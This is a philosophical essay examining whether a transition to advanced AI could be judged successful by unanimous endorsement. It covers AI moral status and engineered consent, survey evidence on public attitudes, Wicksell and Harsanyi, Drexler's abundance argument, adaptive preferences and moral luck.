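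### Animals and AI systems

Animals can be affected by the transition without being able to endorse anything. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows are more likely than not to be conscious. The transition could matter greatly to animals, since advanced AI might make meat from cell cultures cheap enough to replace factory farming, or might make factory farms cheaper to run. But a pig cannot judge that a course of history was justified. If pigs were full members of P, the transition would be certain to fail the criterion, however well they lived.

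A human advocate could answer on a pig's behalf, but this would measure the advocate's opinion. The same problem arises for infants who die young and for people with profound intellectual disabilities, and hardly anyone would say the transition's effect on them doesn't matter. Endorsement therefore cannot be the only measure of success, and somebody has to assess directly how well life goes for those who can't judge the transition.

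AI systems might both have interests and be able to express judgments about how people have treated them. In January 2026, Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic was entertaining the idea that its AI, Claude, might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If this is right, an AI system that was enough like a person would have as good a claim as any human to be asked whether it endorses the transition.

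It is less clear how to count such systems. A developer could run a million copies of one model, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities. Some digital minds might also have more at stake than any human. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". Neither issue makes much difference to a unanimity test, because a single objection blocks it, regardless of how many copies share the objection or how much the objector has at stake.

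Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can later compensate them for restrictions imposed for safety reasons. Anyone who can restart a retired system to compensate it can also ask what it thinks of how people treated it, which is impossible with humans who have died.

### Minds designed to approve

An AI system, unlike anyone else in the group, may get its standards of judgment from the people it is judging. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that AI systems able to evaluate their own creation be "designed and treated so that they are likely to approve" of it. A developer could achieve this by giving the system a good life or by building it to be satisfied with very little. In the second case, unlike the first, the system's approval would be almost no evidence of how its life is going.

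Bostrom and Shulman say that developers should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. They also think that AI systems capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but warn that consent does not reliably protect them if someone has engineered it. An unusually compliant system that never refused anything might copy itself repeatedly to meet market demand, producing "an enormous exploited underclass."

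The philosopher Steve Petersen is much less worried, and in *Designing People to Serve* he defends creating robots that want to do people's chores. A robot that loves doing laundry gets what it wants, unlike an enslaved person, who wants to be free and is stopped by a master. The robot also would not exist if nobody had designed it to want that. Its desires came from an engineer, but people don't choose the evolution and upbringing that give them their desires either. It is hard to say what such a robot could complain about if its life goes well.

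Other philosophers think something is wrong even if the robot has no complaint. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that an AI deserving the same moral consideration as a human should have self-respect and be free to explore values other than those people might selfishly impose on it. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) accepts that building such servants might sometimes do good overall but objects to the manipulative attitude of whoever builds them.

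Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, is a good test case for these views. She devotes herself to a sick girl and ends up in a scrapyard, going over her memories without resentment. If asked whether it was right for everything to happen as it did, she would very likely say yes. Petersen could say that nobody has wronged her, while Schwitzgebel and Garza could say that she lacks the self-respect to see that she might have deserved better.

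The endorsement test doesn't require settling this dispute. Even if Petersen is right that it is fine to build willing servants, their approval is poor evidence that the transition went well, because they would have approved even if it had gone badly. This is a practical reason to give AI systems the freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza want, whether or not the systems have a right to it.

Anthropic accepts a version of this point in its constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants the model to have. Training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so Anthropic does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the company has got things right. It does want to know where Claude disagrees, and says that its decisions could change as a result. It is sensible to treat agreement and disagreement differently here. The training was meant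 to produce agreement, so disagreement is more surprising and more worth investigating, although it could also come from a flaw in the training.

### What extra minds do to the count

Suppose *a* of *n* people endorse the transition (say, 3.2 billion of eight billion), and developers then create *m* new minds, all of which endorse it. The share who endorse it becomes (*a* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*).

| Approving minds added | Share who endorse | People who do not endorse | Unanimous? |
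|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4.8 billion | No |
| 8 billion | 70% | 4.8 billion | No |
| 40 billion | 90% | 4.8 billion | No |
| 472 billion | 99% | 4.8 billion | No |

Developers could meet any required percentage below 100 by adding minds that endorse the transition, without improving anybody's life. If a of n existing minds already endorse it, reaching a share q takes (qn − a) / (1 − q) new ones. Even billions of copies may be feasible, because software is easy to copy. Bostrom and Shulman expect the same problem in elections. They argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies will have to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

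A single dissenter is enough to fail a unanimity test, however many minds approve. If one person out of eight billion objects, adding approving minds brings the share who endorse closer to 100 per cent without ever reaching it. Including contented AI systems therefore cannot turn a failure into a pass, which is an advantage of unanimity over a majority or a supermajority. Only AI systems that object can change the verdict by being included, so a developer who wanted to pass would have a motive to leave them out, never build them, or try to change the humans' opinions instead.

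Unanimity is just as easy to sabotage, though. Even if every human endorsed the transition, a rival company or an individual could prevent unanimity by building one mind designed to disapprove. Excluding any mind whose maker had fixed its answer in advance would rule out both the saboteur's mind and the servile copies. But then somebody would have to decide which objections were genuine, and the developers would have a strong incentive to claim that their critics' objections were not.

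## Must literally everyone endorse it?

Suppose the transition goes so well that each of eight billion people has only a one-in-a-billion chance of dissenting, and that each decides independently. On average, eight people would still dissent. The probability that nobody dissents is (1 − 10⁻⁹) to the power of eight billion, roughly e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. For unanimity to be as likely as not, each person's chance of dissenting would have to be below about 1 in 11.5 billion.

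Real people influence each other, so their judgments are not independent and unanimity could be more likely than this. But the chance of unanimity can't be higher than the chance that the most reluctant person endorses the transition. Suppose an early AI system's mistake killed a man's daughter, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that he will ever think the transition was right. Then the chance of unanimity is at most 1 in 100, even if everyone else endorses it.

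Survey error alone would prevent anyone from measuring unanimity. If one respondent in 100,000 misreads the question, a survey of the whole world will wrongly record 80,000 people as dissenters. A small survey is more likely to miss real dissenters. National polls often question about 2,000 people, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) did in the United States. If all 2,000 endorsed the transition, the true rate of dissent could still be as high as 0.15 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would be 12 million people worldwide.

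Taken literally, the criterion rules out every transition that anyone could bring about. It also rules out stopping AI, since someone dying of a disease that AI might have cured could object. A test that every option fails cannot distinguish good options from terrible ones, so the criterion is useful only if a weaker version keeps what is attractive about it.

### How an earlier upheaval fared

The end of communism in Europe is a useful comparison, because it reorganised whole societies within a few years and pollsters have asked about it since 1991. Pew Research Center's *European Public Opinion Three Decades After the Fall of Communism* (2019) covers 18,979 people in 17 countries. Those in the former Eastern Bloc told interviewers whether they approved of the move to multiparty politics and to a market economy. Aris (2019), in *30 years after fall of Berlin Wall Pew poll finds progress*,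 gives the results for five countries, in per cent:

| | Multiparty politics: approve | Disapprove | Market economy: approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 85 | 8 | 85 | 8 |
| Czech Republic | 82 | 11 | 76 | 16 |
| Hungary | 72 | 20 | 70 | 19 |
| Ukraine | 51 | 35 | 47 | 38 |
| Russia | 43 | 48 | 38 | 51 |

Even in Poland, the 8 per cent who disapproved are about 2.5 million adults. German unification had slightly more support. Roughly nine in ten Germans on both sides of the old border thought it was good for the country.

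The results also depended on when people were asked. In Hungary, approval of multiparty politics fell from 74 per cent in 1991 to 56 per cent in 2009 and then recovered to 72 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Political and economic changes since the fall of communism*. In Ukraine it fell from 72 per cent to 30 per cent, as Pew reported in 2009, and then rose to 51 per cent. In Russia it fell from 61 per cent to 53 per cent and then to 43 per cent.

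In several countries, older people were less likely to approve of the changes. In Slovakia, 84 per cent of people under 35 approved of the market economy, compared with 49 per cent of those aged 60 and over, who had spent much of their working lives under the old system. Life satisfaction rose in the former communist countries between 1991 and 2019, but about half of Russians still disapproved of the changes.

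Pew's question was also easier to say yes to than the endorsement question would be. A Russian could approve of markets and still think the sale of state industries was robbery. Large majorities in the region thought politicians and business people had gained from the changes, while in the median country only 41 per cent thought ordinary people had. If Pew had asked whether it was right for the changes to happen as they did, approval would probably have been lower.

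### Users who wish the product away

People can use a product every day and still wish that nobody had invented it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. A computer would then draw a random offer, and students selected for the study would be paid that amount to deactivate if it was higher than the sum they needed. They had no reason to exaggerate, because their answers could not change the size of the offer. Users needed $55 on average to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram, which suggests that they valued both.

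The researchers then changed the alternative so that every participating student at the university would deactivate, including the student answering. The average TikTok user would pay $24 to make this happen, and the average Instagram user would pay $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something.

To see how both answers can be sincere, let u(1, X) be a student's well-being when she and a share X of other students use TikTok, and u(0, X) her well-being when they use it and she doesn't. Economists usually measure her benefit as u(1, X) − u(0, X), which averaged $55. Her benefit from TikTok existing is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), which averaged −$24. If u(0, 0), her well-being on a campus without TikTok, is set to zero, then u(1, X) is −$24 and u(0, X) is −$79. The average user is $24 worse off because TikTok exists, but she stays because quitting alone would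 make her another $55 worse off.

The students had volunteered for a deactivation study, so they may have been unusually tired of social media. No campus-wide deactivation took place, because the researchers didn't recruit enough people. But a plain survey question produced similar results. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that 57 per cent of participants would prefer a world without TikTok and 58 per cent a world without Instagram. Only 5 per cent felt that way about map and navigation apps. Still, 5 per cent of eight billion people is 400 million, and navigation apps have disrupted far fewer lives than advanced AI would.

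AI could trap people in the same way. An illustrator might pay for an image generator because her competitors have one, while wishing none of them did. Having many users is therefore not evidence that people endorse what AI companies are building.

Pollsters have come close to asking whether people wish AI had never arrived. In a YouGov poll described in TechRadar's *It's not just you*, 42 per cent of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, and 22 per cent were undecided. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, 55 per cent would get rid of it, even though other studies suggest that this age group includes some of the most active users. They may be trapped into using a technology they don't want, but a shortage of entry-level jobs could also explain the pattern.

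*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, 58 per cent of whom would push a button to stop AI from advancing. When asked about futures that AI companies present as success, 65 per cent opposed a world without work and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo calls this "a rejection of AI gone right".

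People give milder answers to other questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In Pew's survey, 37 per cent did so, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Outright opponents are a smaller group. Public Citizen reports that in the Future of Life Institute's survey, 17 per cent thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40 per cent wanted a halt until someone had proved that people could control it.

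None of these respondents was looking back on a completed transition. Their views could improve, as Hungarians' views of multiparty politics did after 2009, or keep worsening, as Russians' did. But opposition would have to fall very far to reach even the 8 per cent recorded in Poland.

### What a veto protects

Unanimity still has one great attraction, which is that nobody can justify one person's ruin by pointing to other people's gains, because her dissent alone is enough for the transition to count as a failure.

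The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell applied this idea to taxation in 1896. He wanted parliaments to vote on each public project together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to go ahead only with nearly unanimous support. Suppose a harbour would cost 90, and three villages value it at 60, 40 and 20. If each village pays 30, the third one loses 10 and votes no. But the harbour is worth 120 in total, so the villages can divide the bill in a way that benefits all of them, such as 45, 30 and 15. If they valued it at only 80 in total, no division would benefit all three. Requiring unanimity therefore blocks projects that cost more than they are worth, and gives the supporters of good projects a reason to share the gains.

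Wicksell settled for near-unanimity because full unanimity lets anyone hold out for a larger share. The harbour creates a surplus of 30, and the third village can refuse to sign until it gets nearly all of that surplus. If the other villages try the same thing, nobody builds the harbour.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this into a general theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Let k be the number of people, out of N, who must agree before a group can act. The harm a member can expect from other people's decisions, E(k), falls as k rises, and reaches zero when k equals N, because she can then block anything. The time and effort needed to reach agreement, D(k), rises with k, steeply so near N, as the last few people bargain harder. The best rule minimises E(k) + D(k), and for most decisions this puts k well below N. But k should be higher when a decision could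 hurt people badly, which is a good argument for demanding very broad agreement before anyone builds superintelligence.

Buchanan and Tullock reserved unanimity for choosing the rules by which later decisions are made. Everyone might agree to settle road-building by majority vote, for example, because someone who loses one vote can expect to win others. This reasoning works less well for the AI transition, which will happen only once, so a person whom it kills or impoverishes can't expect to gain from a later one.

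Asking for endorsement afterwards removes much of the holdout problem. By then the transition has happened, so refusing to endorse it can't block it, and dissenters have nothing to bargain over unless someone has promised to pay them. But some sincere dissent will still come from bad motives; for example, someone might resent the whole transition because it made a relative rich.

Other people will dissent because they have lost power over somebody else. After the American Civil War, many former slaveholders never accepted that emancipation was right. A strict unanimity test would count the end of slavery as a failure, even though the slaveholders lost only what they should never have had. If AI helped bring down a dictatorship, the dictator would presumably dissent too, but his dissent would be a poor reason to think the transition had gone badly.

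### One ruined life and a billion saved minutes

Welfare aggregation gives nobody a veto, and yet its best-known defence starts from a unanimity condition. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks risky prospects in line with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by weighting each outcome by its probability. He assumed that society should rank prospects in the same way. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society should be indifferent too. He proved that society's valuation W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, give or take a constant:

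W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

In outline, the proof first shows that W depends only on the list of individual utilities. If two prospects give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. When a fair coin decides between prospects A and B, each person's expected utility is the average of what A and B would give her, and society's value for the coin toss must likewise be the average of its values for A and B. If W averages this way for every pair of prospects and all odds, it must be a weighted sum.

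Further assumptions constrain the weights. They are all positive if society prefers any option that someone prefers and nobody opposes. They are equal if utilities are comparable between people and society should treat everyone alike.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society should also care about giving people fair chances. If two patients need the only available kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them. But if society values the two outcomes equally, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that it should be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a patient. Anyone who agrees with Diamond can reject the assumption that society should rank gambles by expected utility, and then the theorem no longer applies.

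Adding up gains and losses can also justify treating one person terribly. Imagine an AI system that saves a billion people one minute of paperwork each, but wrongly identifies one man as a murderer, so that he spends ten years in prison. A billion minutes is about 1,900 years. Even if a minute in prison is a hundred times as bad as a minute of paperwork, his sentence is only as bad as 1,000 years of paperwork, so the gains exceed the loss. With enough users, the gains would exceed the loss however badly the system treated him.

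The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a famous example of this problem in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Heavy equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour to run, and his injury won't get any worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching, because we have to be able to justify our conduct to each person separately. Jones's hour of agony is far worse than any single viewer missing part of a match, and nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment.

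Unanimous endorsement handles this case badly. If the station leaves Jones until the final whistle, he will probably dissent. If it interrupts the match, some fan will dissent. Both choices fail because the test gives a missed goal as much weight as an hour of electric shocks. One advantage of the test is that it leaves the judgment to Jones, who may be a fan himself and say afterwards that the station was right to wait.

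Comparing people one at a time creates its own difficulties. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five others from drowning, no individual has a stronger complaint than any other, but most people think she should save the five. Scanlon argues that numbers can break a tie between equally serious complaints. Critics doubt that he can allow this without bringing aggregation back in.

Risk is a bigger difficulty for a change on the scale of AI. Suppose all eight billion people accept a vaccine that prevents colds for life but carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Harsanyi's society would have to approve, since everyone prefers it. But about 8,000 people will die, and their complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about colds. Philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about whether to consider the complaints people could make beforehand, when each person faces only a tiny risk,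 or afterwards. It is hard to see how cars could be permissible if only complaints afterwards count, but counting only complaints beforehand would let a developer justify thousands of predictable deaths by spreading the risk thinly enough.

### Weaker versions

The simplest way to relax the criterion is to require a high level of endorsement instead of unanimity. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the transition could pass despite 80 million dissenters, roughly the population of Germany. It would pass whether they were people all over the world who find the new machines distasteful or an ethnic minority that lost its land to data centres. A stricter rule could require 99 per cent within every country, occupation and age group, but somebody would have to choose the groups, and the smaller the groups, the closer the rule comes to unanimity.

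No change in Pew's survey would come close to a threshold of 99 per cent either. Poland would pass at 80 per cent, but the same threshold worldwide would allow 1.6 billion dissenters.

Scanlon's theory suggests a better way to relax the criterion, which is to count only reasonable objections. He holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends largely on how the objector's burden compares with the burdens the alternatives would put on others. On this version, the transition passes if nobody could reasonably reject principles permitting what its makers did. The man in prison could reasonably reject a principle that let developers ignore wrongful convictions, because the alternative would take each user only a minute. A slaveholder could not reasonably reject emancipation, because keeping slavery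 would put a far heavier burden on the people he had enslaved.

The drawback is that a survey can no longer settle the matter, because somebody has to judge whether each objection is reasonable. Even judges who can recognise a good complaint would still need to ask everyone, and ask dissenters for their reasons, to uncover harms that no official had recorded. The wrongly convicted man, for example, may be the only person who knows that he is innocent. The reasonable-objection version therefore keeps the most valuable part of unanimity, which is that one person's complaint can be enough to rule out success, without letting anyone veto the transition out of envy or over lost privilege.

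Compensation is meant to remove dissent instead of discounting it. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually pay. That would not win the losers' endorsement, since nobody endorses a loss because someone else could have paid for it. Actual payments would be closer to what Wicksell had in mind, and they could probably win over many people who had lost only income.

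They would also encourage people to exaggerate their losses. Bursztyn and colleagues could get honest answers because they presented a campus-wide shutdown of TikTok as a real possibility. Nobody could make a believable offer to undo the AI transition, so a similar experiment couldn't reveal how much a dissenter had lost. Payments can go to the wrong people, too. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. A rule that paid whoever objected most would risk making the same mistake.

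Some people would refuse to endorse the transition no matter how much compensation they were offered, such as a father whose daughter was killed by an AI system. Others might accept the money and stop complaining without changing their minds. But if generous compensation were already in place, the remaining dissent would be easier to interpret, because fewer dissenters would be people who had only lost money.

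## Could abundance leave everyone better off by their own standards?

Compensating people who lose from the transition would be much easier if AI made the world vastly richer. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) argues that AI could create so much wealth that fighting over shares would be foolish. He expects AI to automate nearly every task, including AI research, and asks what would happen if this multiplied resources a thousandfold. His aim is a future that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer, which falls a little short of unanimity.

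### The arithmetic

Suppose A and B each hold half of the world's resources, and call the total 1. If the total grows by half and A takes nine tenths of the new total, B's share falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and A takes nine tenths, B still has 100, which is 200 times what B started with.

To illustrate how much extra resources are worth, Drexler assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same utility whether someone is poor or rich. A party whose resources go from r₀ to r₁ gains ln(r₁/r₀) units of utility.

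| Share of the new total | Gain if the total grows by half | Gain if it grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Nine tenths | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| One tenth | −1.20 | 5.30 |

Keeping a half share while the total grows a thousandfold adds 6.9 units. Raising that share to nine tenths without any growth would add only 0.59, so the growth is worth almost twelve times as much as the larger share.

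Trying to take nearly everything is also risky, because it starts a conflict. Suppose that if A fought and lost, the growth would never happen and A would keep what it has now. On the figures in the table, A should fight only if its chance of winning is above 6.91/7.50, or 92 per cent. If the total grew by only half, a 41 per cent chance would be enough.

These odds depend on the fight putting the growth at risk. With logarithmic utility, taking nine tenths instead of half adds 0.59 to a party's utility at any level of wealth. Once the growth has happened, a party that would be left with one tenth if it lost needs a 73 per cent chance of winning to make a fight worthwhile, the same chance as today. The parties therefore have to make their deal before the growth, while they still have it to lose, and something has to hold them to the deal afterwards.

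Drexler recognises that resources are only part of the problem. People object to others' wealth and security partly because the powerful use these advantages at everyone else's expense, so he also wants to reduce oppression. He hopes that purely defensive weapons could end arms races, though in the talk he does not explain how anyone would build them.

### People whom more wealth would not satisfy

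Logarithmic utility probably describes most people fairly well. Arel (2025) claims in *Viatopia and Buy-In* that most people are "satisficers", content once they have met their core needs and desires. But some people have goals that more resources would always advance. Someone who wants there to be as many happy beings as possible may value the millionth galaxy as much as the first. If A's utility rises in proportion to its resources, A gains 499.5 units by keeping half of the larger total and another 400 by taking nine tenths. A should then fight if its chance of winning is above 56 per cent.

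Such people may become more common. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests that reflection aided by superintelligence could lead more people to such views, and that very rich people may turn to whichever of their desires diminishes most slowly, even a selfish one. The abundance Drexler relies on could therefore increase the number of people to whom his argument does not apply.

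People who care about rank are another difficulty. Suppose B's utility is the logarithm of its own resources plus k times the logarithm of the ratio of its resources to A's. If A and B have equal shares and both grow a thousandfold, the ratio stays the same and B gains 6.9 units. If B instead takes nine tenths of the present total, it gains 0.59 + 2.2k, which is more than 6.9 if k is above about 2.9. Drexler's answer is to preserve everyone's relative wealth, so that billionaires build starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. That would keep anyone from losing rank, but it would also keep the people at the bottom from gaining any. It also wouldn't protect standing that has little to do with wealth. People admire a surgeon partly because so few others can do what she does, and she would lose that however rich AI made her.

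Other people object to the change itself. A fisherman who wants his village to go on living by fishing has no use for a thousand times as many fish. If he cares only about his own village, abundance may still help, because a very rich society can afford to leave the village alone. But if he is appalled that people anywhere are handing their work over to machines, he wants other people to live differently, and no share of the proceeds will give him that.

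### Liberty and other people's lives

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that when people have preferences about each other's lives, Pareto improvement can conflict with even a little personal liberty. Suppose a society's rule for choosing between outcomes must work whatever preferences people have, rank one outcome above another whenever everybody does, and give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each. Sen showed that any such rule will sometimes rank outcomes in a circle, leaving no best choice.

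His example concerns a prudish man, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he delights in the idea of making him do so, and would next prefer to read it himself.

If the prude has the final say over his own reading, "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it". If the lewd man has the same right, "the lewd man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd man reads it", so the ranking is circular. If each man does as he likes, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would prefer it the other way round.

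People could have similar preferences about each other's brain implants or AI companions. Greater wealth wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the cost of the book didn't cause it.

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive such rights. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man promised not to, and both would be happier. But somebody would have to check that the prude was really reading and that the lewd man had no copy hidden at home. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad", so such a deal might become feasible. But many people would refuse to endorse a society in which AI systems policed what they read, even if every contract was voluntary.

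### Trade and threats

Trade works better when people with different values want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a utopia of a familiar kind, while a minority wants the greatest possible total of well-being. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also sometimes share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

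The gains from trade shrink when each side wants as much as possible of something very specific. Two believers who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, since nobody can worship both gods at once. This is one reason Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that trade would reliably lead to a future close to the best possible. Leaving everyone better off than today is a much weaker requirement, and they think satisfying people whose wants are limited could take a very small share of cosmic resources.

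Moorhouse and MacAskill are more worried about threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he does, both are better off than if he refuses and she carries out the threat, so the transfer looks like a Pareto improvement. But Bob would have been better off still if Alice had never existed. The binding commitments that would make trade reliable could also make threats more credible. A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last.

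### Better off and still opposed

Bob's payment counts as an improvement only because the alternative is so bad. An unfair starting point can also make an outcome count as an improvement, even without a threat. If a dictator seized a family's land in 1990 and AI later multiplied everyone's wealth a thousandfold, the family would be far better off, but so would the dictator's children, who would still own the land. The family might reasonably refuse to endorse the transition because it made the theft permanent, even though they were better off by their own standards.

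People may also object that they could have had more. In the example with A and B, the party with one tenth of the larger total is 200 times richer than before, but an equal split would have made it 1,000 times richer. Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that people care about this. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Many people reject offers of less than about a fifth even though they lose money by doing so, whereas they would lose nothing by refusing to endorse the transition.

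People can also welcome the result but object to how it came about, just as they can object to a coup even if the junta then governs well. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill sets aside the question of whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process. But people judging whether it was right for the transition to happen as it did are also judging the process, so they can't ignore that question.

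### Improvements that go round in a circle

So far we have assumed that each person's standards stay the same, but a transition that takes decades will change what people want. People might consider every step an improvement by the standards they hold at the time and still end up in the situation they started in.

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has studied this problem since 1971. He gives an example with three options, A, B and C, in which a person's ranking depends on which option she is used to.

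| Used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

A hypothetical example fits these rankings. In A people do most of the work, in B AI systems do the work while people make the decisions, and in C AI systems make the decisions as well. People in A want help with the work but don't want to give up the decisions, so they move to B. After some years they find the decisions a burden and move to C. There they miss having something to do, so they go back to A, ending where they started even though each move was an improvement by their standards at the time.

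Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, calls preferences adaptive if people who find a change attractive beforehand still prefer it once they are used to it. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. The preferences in the table are adaptive in this sense. People used to B prefer it to A, people used to C prefer it to B, and people who have returned to A prefer it to C. Everyone could therefore endorse each step, before and after taking it, and still end up back at A.

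His main result is that such circles are impossible under some further assumptions. The options must be quantities of goods that can vary continuously, and people must always prefer more of everything. He also assumes a kind of regularity. With two goods, if a change in tastes alters which combinations a person considers exactly as good as her present one, no other combination can be exactly as good as her present one both before and after the change. With more goods, he needs another condition to rule out unnecessary detours. The summary of von Weizsäcker (2014), *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states that improvements never run in a circle "if and only if" preferences are adaptive, but his three-option example shows that the result depends on these extra assumptions.

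A simpler argument of his conveys the idea. Suppose utility is measurable on one scale even as tastes change, and that people get the most from any situation once they are used to it. Let U(x; y) be the utility of x to someone used to y. If she moves from A to B and then to C, choosing an improvement each time,

U(A; A) < U(B; A) ≤ U(B; B) < U(C; B) ≤ U(C; C).

Each move raises her utility, and getting used to the new situation never lowers it. If moving back to A were also an improvement and she got used to A again, U(A; A) would have to be higher than it was at the start, which is impossible. This version compares utility across different tastes, which many economists think is meaningless. The full theorem avoids the comparison but needs the assumptions above.

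Those assumptions suit groceries better than a transition to advanced AI. A country may not be able to hand over control of its nuclear weapons in small increments, the way it can buy butter. And if Arel is right that most people are content once they have enough, that undermines von Weizsäcker's assumption that people always want more of everything. It does help Drexler's argument, because contented people have less reason to fight.

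Where the theorem holds, it can extend to whole societies. Von Weizsäcker shows that if a person's long-run choices do not depend on the tastes she started with, there is a fixed function V that is higher for y than for x exactly when a chain of improvements leads from x to y. A chain of Pareto improvements raises V for at least one person and lowers it for nobody, so the chain cannot return to its starting point. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2005) also sketches an extension to people who influence each other's tastes. He admits that preferring such a chain to standing still involves a "no envy assumption", since a person has to welcome a small gain even when her neighbour's is much larger, and people who care about rank may not.

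Adaptive preferences also make agreement beforehand a better guide to approval afterwards. If a town wants a bridge enough to pay for it, residents will value it even more once they are used to crossing it, so they will still think it was worth building. But von Weizsäcker describes new products that most people would have rejected in advance and that they approve of once somebody has introduced them. He regards this as a strength of markets, which can bring about improvements that a majority would have voted down. An AI company could say the same about its own products, but later approval would not show that people would have agreed to them beforehand.

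Even a chain of willing steps that never returns to its start can end in an outcome the person did not originally want. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, considers someone who prefers x to z but would willingly move from x to y and then from y to z. Von Weizsäcker's function V ranks z above x, so a planner who relied on it might force her straight to z for her own good. Vanberg points out that people also acquire bad habits such as smoking and drinking gradually, and it is much less plausible that they would choose the whole path if they could see it in advance.

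The transition could follow the same pattern. A woman who would refuse today to let AI systems run her country might accept a dozen smaller handovers over thirty years and be content with the result. Vanberg describes a form of individualism on which it doesn't matter whether x or z is truly better for her, as long as she is free to choose. On that view, the gradual route is acceptable if she could have refused each step, but forcing her to make the whole change at once is not. However, one citizen can rarely refuse a handover that the rest of her country has accepted.

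## Does a good result vindicate a reckless gamble?

People can end up better off because of a decision that nobody should have made. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, imagines a parent who takes a child's modest college fund to the slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money but can hardly endorse the decision. Casinos set slot machines to take in more than they pay out, and the decision would have been the same if the parent had lost everything.

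If a company took a large risk of killing everyone and no one died, the whole world would be in that child's position. Philosophers call the general problem moral luck, a term from a pair of 1976 papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Nagel compares two drivers who have both neglected their brakes. One hits and kills a child who runs into the road, while the other gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver far more, although the two differ only in luck. Nagel saw the same pattern in politics. If the American Revolution had ended in a bloody defeat, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots. He found it hard to give up either the principle that people are responsible only for what they control or the practice of judging them by results.

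Williams gives results a larger role. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thinks only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, and that even success may not justify it to his family. Under a unanimity test, the choice would fail if his wife didn't endorse it, even if millions of people admired the paintings.

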